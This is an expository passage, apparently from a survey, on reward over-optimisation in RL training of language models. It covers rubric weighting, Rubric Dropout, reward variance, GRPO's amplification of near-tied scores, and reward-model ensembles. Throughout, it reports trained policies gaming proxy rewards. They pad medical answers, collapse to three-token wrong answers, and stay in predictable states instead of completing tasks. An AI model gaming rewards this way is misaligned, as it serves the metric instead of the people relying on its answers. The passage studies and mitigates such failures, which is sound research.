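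### Easy criteria in place of critical ones

In a rubric's weighted sum, points from one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, including one for sending the patient to hospital and one for reminding them to drink water. A response that omits the hospital advice loses 0.1, but can regain it by adding the reminder. The policy may already be able to write the reminder, whereas deciding who needs a hospital takes clinical reasoning.

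*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases change the rubric reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase produced.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the weighted sum. Its coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness (the score on separate criteria agreed by physicians) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria test, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

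### Criteria that must all hold

The researchers' remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only when the response meets all of them. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected reward from a group is

(weight of the group / total weight) · p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …

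When the policy earns a group's reward only by meeting every criterion in it, improving on one criterion adds more to the expected reward if the policy is already likely to meet the others. Consider a rubric with one group of three equally weighted criteria. The policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a critical one 20% of the time. Under a plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the expected reward starts at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Raising an easy criterion to 100% adds 0.018, and raising the critical one to 30% adds 0.081, or 4.5 times as much.

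The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table shows results for the medical policy.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
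| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

Strict grouping may not be necessary. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit within each group (36.3). In all three methods, no criterion earns points by itself. A drawback of strict grouping is that responses that each miss a different criterion all get nothing. When all the criteria were merged into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets.

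Under every version, the trained policy's answers were far less appropriate than the untrained model's. Credit still adds up across groups, so adding material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. On science questions, where the criteria demand real derivations, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss on medical questions mainly to how the reward combines criteria, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what their rubrics leave out. The two explanations are compatible, since regrouping the same criteria recovered only part of the loss.

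### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but ignores a random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The aim is to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to appear well organised.

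The researchers trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality on separate sets of questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest policy's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

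| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the twelfth. Each figure comes from a single run, so the best rate for each policy is uncertain. In a wider test on the largest medical policy, dropout rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, and 60% did slightly worse.

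Dropout doesn't remove the incentive to replace critical criteria with easy ones. Averaged over the random choices, a response's lead over the others in its group shrinks by the same proportion whatever it consists of, and GRPO's normalisation largely cancels such a change of scale. What differs is the noise. If a response leads by amounts d₁, d₂ and so on for the separate criteria, after weighting, and each criterion has probability f of being ignored, the variance of its total lead is

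f · (1 − f) · (d₁² + d₂² + …).

At f = 0.5, a lead of 4 points on one criterion has a variance of 4, while a lead of 1 point on each of four criteria has a variance of 1. Progress that depends on a single criterion is therefore noisier and perhaps slower. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation, for why dropout works.

Randomly ignoring criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and each independently has a 50% chance of being ignored, the trick goes unrewarded only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout ignores similar criteria together, so the trick goes unrewarded 50% of the time again. This improved the late scores further for every policy size in both subjects.

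Even with dropout, quality fell after its peak. On science questions, the largest policy lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the no-dropout run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5, about ten points above the best late average with ordinary dropout. But finding that peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

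## How small score differences steer a policy when rewards are nearly equal

A reward model rarely gives two responses identical scores, but it often gives them nearly equal ones. The effect of a 0.001 difference depends on the training algorithm. If updates are proportional to score differences, the policy hardly changes. If the algorithm rescales the differences within each prompt's group of responses, as GRPO does, a difference of 0.001 can change the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

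### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of these scores by the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because responses the policy almost never writes contribute almost nothing to it.

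Training by policy gradient follows the direction

∇E[r(y)] = E[(r(y) − mean) · ∇log π(y)],

where ∇log π(y) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes response y more likely. Each response's contribution is proportional to its distance from the mean score. If all the likely responses score close to the mean, every contribution is small and the objective is almost flat.

The theorem gives a minimum for the time that the average reward needs to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum grows in proportion to

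V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Shrinking every gap to a tenth of its size divides V by 100, which makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long. Shrinking the gaps to a thousandth makes it 100 times as long. A weak gradient at the start isn't enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues therefore show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance, which rules out rapid growth.

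The limit applies to any reward, including the gold reward and its negative, so it slows both rises and falls in the gold reward. A nearly flat proxy therefore delays over-optimisation as well as improvement. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and unlike GRPO, its objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### Accurate but slow

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure their variance. Razin and colleagues construct two extreme cases for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every response. One reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives all the likely responses almost the same score, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above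 everything else, and the policy learns to write that response fairly quickly unless it very rarely produced it at the start. Scoring one response far above the rest is harmful only when that response is poor.

Best-of-n sampling ignores the size of the gaps, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with an open reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the mix of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that ranked responses the same way but with smaller gaps between their scores. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold reward, all on a common scale.

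| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised it more than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful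 of reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made accurate but low in variance.

The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

High variance alone was not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But because it was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise more than with the other models. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a single ranking of reward models can mislead a developer.

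Razin and colleagues tried multiplying every score by a constant to increase the variance, since doubling the scores quadruples it, but saw the same pattern as before in preliminary experiments. They point out that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few sampled responses may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies.

### When every response ties

Rewards that are nearly equal still provide a faint training signal, which disappears when they are exactly equal. With a pass/fail reward, exact ties become more common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of being entirely correct (0.95⁸), in which case it provides no training signal for GRPO.

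In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Over the same period, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

PAPO adds another way to distinguish between correct answers. An AI judge grades the reasoning in each correct answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. PAPO normalises these grades among the correct answers only and adds them to the ordinary pass/fail advantage. A group of correct answers now produces a signal whenever their grades differ, and the grades can't raise a wrong answer's advantage. With PAPO, accuracy reached 51.3%.

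The restriction to correct answers appears to matter. When Tan and colleagues used the judge's grades as the whole reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% and then collapsed to 2.4%, while responses grew longer and the reward reached its maximum. Multiplying each grade by the pass/fail result prevented the collapse but raised the peak only to 46.7%. The researchers attribute this limited gain to the single normalisation, which lets the pass/fail gap outweigh differences in reasoning in groups with both right and wrong answers.

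### An optimal policy that jumps

The judge in PAPO deliberately breaks ties. Xu analyses what happens when some tiny, possibly accidental, difference in reward breaks them instead.

The analysis treats writing as a series of choices of the next token. The value of a token, Q(s, a), is the total reward from adding token a to the text so far, s, and choosing optimally from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ never differ by more than ε, their optimal values satisfy

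|Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

Optimal values are continuous in the reward, because changing the reward by at most ε at every step changes any optimal value by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, changing the reward by 0.001 changes any optimal value by at most 0.01.

A small change in rewards can completely change the optimal policy when the rewards are nearly equal. Suppose the policy makes a single choice between A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 1 + δ. The optimal policy always chooses A if δ is −0.001 and always chooses B if δ is 0.001. The best achievable reward changes by only 0.001, but the probability of choosing B goes from 0 to 100%.

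Xu proves that this happens wherever a finite number of actions, at least two, tie for best. The proof raises the value of one tied action by ε and leaves the other tied actions alone. It then works backwards to a reward function that produces these values, using

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[highest value at the next step].

When several actions are tied for optimal, changing the reward by at most ε(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, can make any one of them the only optimal action. Since ε can be any positive number, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the policy. If the policy had been choosing evenly among m tied actions, the switch moves (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten. The optimal policy is continuous in the reward where one action is strictly best and remains so under small changes in the reward.

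Switching between tied responses doesn't change the proxy score, but it can greatly reduce quality if the proxy leaves something out. For example, if a checker grades only the final answer, a slight preference for brevity could replace careful solutions with lucky guesses. Developers can also use this effect deliberately. Xu suggests a small bonus for answers in the required format, or a small penalty for length, which makes the shortest correct answer uniquely optimal.

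### Restoring continuity with randomness

Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, to the reward. The optimal policy is then

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where Q now includes the value of future entropy. If two rewards differ by at most ε, the share of probability that moves between the two optimal policies is at most ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

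The table applies this to the choice between A and B, with α = 0.1.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of B without entropy | Chance of B with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0% | 49.75% |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | 50% |
| 1 | 1.001 | 100% | 50.25% |

A continuous change can still be steep. With α = 0.0001, the chance of B would go from almost 0% to almost 100% over the same range.

Entropy regularisation makes the policy sometimes choose worse actions. If B earns 0.2 less than A and α is 0.1, the policy still chooses B 12% of the time and loses 0.024 in average reward. The loss grows with the number of alternatives. With a thousand options that each earn 0.2 less than A, the policy would choose A less than 1% of the time. A language model has far more possible outputs, and Razin and colleagues note that this is why entropy regularisation often brings no noticeable improvement in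 language generation.

The KL penalty also smooths the policy, but it keeps the policy close to its starting point instead of spreading probability across all responses. Under the formula π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), with β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.001 raises the odds of one response over another by 1%. In theory, a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty should therefore barely respond to such small differences, but GRPO's normalisation amplifies them.

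### Dividing by a tiny spread

Suppose four responses score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their mean is 0.7015 and their standard deviation is 0.00112. GRPO's normalisation turns them into advantages of

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.373 and produce the same advantages. Multiplying all the scores in a group by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the advantages. The advantages preserve the order and relative spacing of the scores but not the absolute size of the gaps.

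This also weakens the KL penalty. The division makes the reward's part of the update about 900 times larger in the first group (1/0.00112), while the penalty stays as it was. A simple case shows how far the effect can go. Take two responses that start out equally likely, and let one of them lead by δ. If the policy writes the leader with probability p, the standard deviation of the scores is δ√(p(1 − p)). The reward's effect on the log-odds of the leader is then

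δ · p(1 − p) / (δ√(p(1 − p))) = √(p(1 − p)),

and δ has cancelled. The penalty's opposing effect is β · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)). For any β below about 1.5, the reward's effect is larger at every p, so the policy keeps moving towards the leader however small the lead. The calculation assumes very large groups. In small groups the policy does settle eventually, but where it settles still doesn't depend on δ.

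GRPO therefore avoids the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe, but the direction of its updates may depend on score differences too small to be meaningful.

### Illusory advantages in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for reward hacking in image generators. Reward models tend to give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt, and dividing by the small standard deviation of those scores produces what they call an "illusory advantage". They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with two reward models. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark while the reward rose. With HPSv2, whose scores were closer together, the images became heavily oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160. The earlier collapse with HPSv2 fits their explanation, but the two reward models may differ in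 many other ways that could also account for it.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A preference model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins (its win rate). The results below are from UniGenBench, the researchers' own test of how faithfully images follow a prompt.

| Training reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
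| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the preference model | 69.46 |

The control in the fourth row keeps the same reward model and changes only the form of the reward. This change greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but raised the score by only 0.7 points. Most of the improvement in the last row must therefore come from the preference model's better judgements.

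Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread the rewards out between 0 and 1, but the normalisation cancels that benefit. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After normalisation, these give the same advantages as scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, so a near-tie still produces a full-sized update.

Win rates do change the advantages when scores are unevenly spaced. If the fourth image scores 0.750 instead of 0.703, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and gives the other three nearly equal advantages between −0.62 and −0.53. With win rates, the fourth image still gets 1.34 and the other three remain clearly separated. This limits how much one isolated high score can influence the policy, which may be why the control produced fewer dark images.

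The extra comparisons are practical for small groups. Reward calculation time rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

### The dark room

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests amplification more thoroughly. Its small score differences came from a rule-scored shaping reward, a hand-designed bonus meant to speed up learning, rather than from a learned reward model. The results therefore show how the normalisation affects small differences in general, but not how often reward models produce harmful ones.

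Wang trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the model also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a rule marked the prediction with a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus for step t was

λ · (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)), with λ = 0.1.

Over an episode, these bonuses add up to λ times the change from the first score to the last, so they change the total reward by at most 0.1. That seems negligible next to a reward of 10 for success.

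But early in training, all four attempts at a task often fail. The prediction bonuses are then almost the only difference between them. If attempt i has a total bonus of λsᵢ, its advantage is

(λsᵢ − λ · mean) / (λ · std) = (sᵢ − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of s. The coefficient λ cancels, so making the bonus smaller makes no difference. A small penalty for invalid actions also varied between attempts, and the cancellation holds only while the prediction bonus accounts for most of the spread.

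Wang tested the prediction by setting λ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In failed groups, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at all three settings, and every run ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. Advantages can get this large because the software normalises every step of all four attempts together, in pools of up to 200 values.

The failure took the same form for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Prediction accuracy reached 100%, success fell to zero, and episodes ran to the 50-step limit. The policy had learned to stay in situations where it could predict everything. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in theories of the brain, the question of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. As the policy succeeded less often, more groups contained only failures, which gave the prediction bonus still more influence.

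The table shows success rates near the end of training for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Additional reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 49.5% |
| Prediction bonus | Standard | 1.0% |
| Prediction bonus | Standard, without groups that all failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction bonus | Mean subtracted, no division | 51.6% |
| None | Mean subtracted, no division | 52.6% |
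| Random values with the same variance | Standard | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still did not help. Neither 120 further training steps, nor reducing λ to zero, nor removing the division restored a policy that had already collapsed.

When the values were random, amplified noise cut the policy's success rate by about half but didn't drive it to zero, because the noise contained nothing the policy could learn to increase. The success rate collapsed completely only when the policy could control the small differences. Most of these figures come from single runs, each checked on only 32 episodes at a time, so gaps of a few points mean little.

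The effect doesn't require groups in which every attempt fails. The prediction bonus also ruined training in WebShop, a simulated online shopping task that gives partial credit. With the full catalogue, the policy performed as well as under ordinary training for about 60 steps and then collapsed.

### Shorter and shorter wrong answers

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same failure with a length penalty in maths. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, minus up to 0.3 for length. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage, although it is no closer to being right. Yu calls this a phantom advantage.

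A common safeguard is to leave out groups whose answers offer no useful contrast. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, and samples new ones. But some software lets developers choose which score the filter checks. If they choose a total reward that depends partly on length, a group of wrong answers can pass the filter because the answers differ in length.

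Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K school maths problems for 40 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 71.5%. The table gives averages over four runs with standard GRPO and results from single runs without the division.

| Groups left out | Standard GRPO | No division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with all answers right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

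In the collapsed runs, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Before the policy collapsed, the filter on total reward removed about 2 groups out of 32, and the filter on correctness removed 16 to 24.

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation helps because it shrinks the updates from groups whose rewards are nearly equal. In a typical group of wrong answers, rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05. With the division, the advantages reach about ±1.4, as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers. Without it, they reach about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a mixed group, so real successes have more influence on the policy.

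The outcome also depends on what the small differences reward. When Yu reversed the length penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored highest, accuracy after 40 steps was 73.6% even without a filter. When wrong answers in the expected format scored highest, accuracy was 74.5%. A longer or better-formatted attempt can still contain a solution, whereas a three-token answer leaves no room for working. Each result comes from a single short run, so they don't show that such rewards are safe over longer training.

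Exposure also depends on problem difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of the problems had at most one completely failed group in each batch of 32. On harder problems, the same model's accuracy fell to zero with standard GRPO and no filter, and rose to 67.5% when Yu removed the division.

### Weighting scores by reliability

Filtering by outcome needs a separate test of success, which open-ended writing usually lacks. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two judges to score each response and reduces the influence of responses that the training judge rates much higher than the other judge does. In the paper's medical experiment, with scores from 0 to 1, a response keeps its full weight if the training judge's score is up to about 0.16 above the other judge's. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3.

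These weights enter the calculation before normalisation. Suppose three responses score 0 and a fourth has an unreliable high score. GRPO gives the three an advantage of −0.58 each and the fourth 1.73. Applying a weight of 0.1 to the fourth response after normalisation reduces its advantage to 0.17 but leaves the other three at −0.58, so the policy still learns to avoid them because of a score that the developer doesn't trust. If the weight is applied before normalisation, the fourth response's advantage is at most 0.1 and the others' are at most 0.033 in magnitude.

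STAR-GRPO also measures the spread of scores across the whole batch of prompts instead of separately for each prompt. The method aims to limit unsupported scores, but the shared scale should also help with near-ties. A gap of 0.001 in one group produces only a tiny advantage if scores for other prompts differ by 0.1 or more. If every group in the batch has nearly equal scores, the shared spread shrinks too and much of this protection disappears.

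Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and applied a rubric, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave a second opinion without a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided an independent evaluation.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Credited criteria that the independent judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

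The policy earned a slightly lower proxy reward and gave better answers. The method changes the weights, the normalisation and the information available to training at once, so a comparison with plain GRPO can't show how much the shared scale contributed. It also can't detect an error that both judges make.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies treat a near-tie very differently. The table shows what each does to the four scores from 0.700 to 0.703.

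| Method | Largest advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.34 | Amplifies noise as much as real differences |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.0015 | Learns little from small differences that are real |
| Filtering by outcome | 0 if all four pass or all four fail | Needs a separate measure of success |
| Win rates | 1.34 | Still amplifies near-ties, and needs many comparisons |
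| Reliability weighting with a shared scale | Close to 0 if scores for other prompts vary much more | Needs a second judge with different errors |

Removing the division has the strongest experimental support. It prevented collapse in both Wang's and Yu's experiments and requires no extra computation. Filtering was just as effective in Yu's experiments, but it left Wang's policy about ten points below one trained the ordinary way. Wang's filter removed between 23% and 77% of the training samples at each step, and the prediction bonus still affected groups in which some attempts succeeded.

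Both sets of experiments used small differences that were irrelevant to the task or worse, so their results favour methods that ignore such differences. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every small gap in the compressed gold reward was correct. If the compression had multiplied all the scores by a constant, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would have undone it, and training would have been identical to training on the original gold reward. Merging near-equal scores into one grade would have discarded those correct differences.

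Whether to amplify small differences depends on how often the reward model ranks near-tied responses correctly. Its overall accuracy doesn't measure this well, because most test pairs are easier to tell apart than responses from the same policy to the same prompt. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the proxy that was most accurate on the dataset's responses ranked 76.2% of those pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs in which the policy had written both responses.

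## Ensembles of reward models

A developer with one reward model can't use its scores to tell an excellent response from one the model overrates, because both score highly. An ensemble, or group of reward models, can help if the models make different mistakes. If one model gives a response a 7 and three others give it a 1, the 7 looks suspicious. Developers can lower the reward for responses on which the models disagree.

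### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k, the combined reward is one of these:

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty: m − λ · [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²] / k

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement among the reward models. The table applies the rules to four invented responses, with four reward models and λ = 0.5.

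| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| False peak in one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.50 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Excellent answer that one model underrates | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| False peak in all four models | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the false peak in one model above the good answer. The fourth model overrates the false peak by 6 points, and averaging cuts this error to 1.5, which is still larger than the difference of 1 in quality between the two answers. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the good answer above the false peak. But the minimum ranks the excellent answer last because of a single low score, and none of the rules detects a false peak that all four models share.

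Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

reward = −c · log(average of e^(−rᵢ/c)).

This formula gives the lowest value, over all possible weightings of the reward models, of the weighted average score plus c times the KL divergence from equal weights. Giving more weight to the pessimistic models lowers the average but increases the KL term. When c is very large, the weights stay almost equal and the result approaches the mean. As c approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c).

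Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 7 are far from normally distributed. With c = 1, the exact formula gives 1.29, whereas the matching variance penalty gives −0.88, which is lower than any of the four scores. The variance penalty penalises an unusually high score as much as an unusually low one. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

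Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to have the same zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', its score is always the minimum and the other models have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss, which centres each pair of scores near zero. The mean doesn't need this correction when comparing responses to the same prompt, because the constants shift all their mean scores by the same amount.

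### The first experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in most runs, proxies of only 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

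In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the final gold reward by about 30%, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but optimising the minimum or penalising variance did not.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did prevent it, without notably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and the policy ended up with a much lower gold reward. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit from the KL penalty.

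The conservative rules may have helped by discouraging responses that some reward models scored much higher than others. With noisy labels, PPO on the mean score moved the policy towards such responses, and the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew only about 20%.

Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model added little. Most values of λ worked. Choosing one good reward model in advance would have been difficult, because the proxy with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did.

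The sample answers show a limit to these gains. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided the repetition, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the city centre. Reward models this small are unlikely to have learned the distance, so their disagreement couldn't expose the mistake.

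### Different pretraining, different errors

The five proxies in those experiments all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether sharing a pretrained model makes reward models' errors too similar. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

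All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. In a summarisation task with the largest models, the average summary scored 0.67. The summary that one model ranked best of 64 scored 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. Comparison with models that shared its pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparison with models that did not.

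The next table, which again covers the largest models, shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary response from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
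| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Judgements by a separate model, PaLM 2, confirmed that different pretraining gave ensembles an advantage on summaries, but showed no significant difference between the types of ensemble on the assistant's answers.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and produced clearer over-optimisation. The table shows the average score the larger reward model gave the assistant. In these runs, the smallest reward models supplied the training reward, and the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

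| KL coefficient | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

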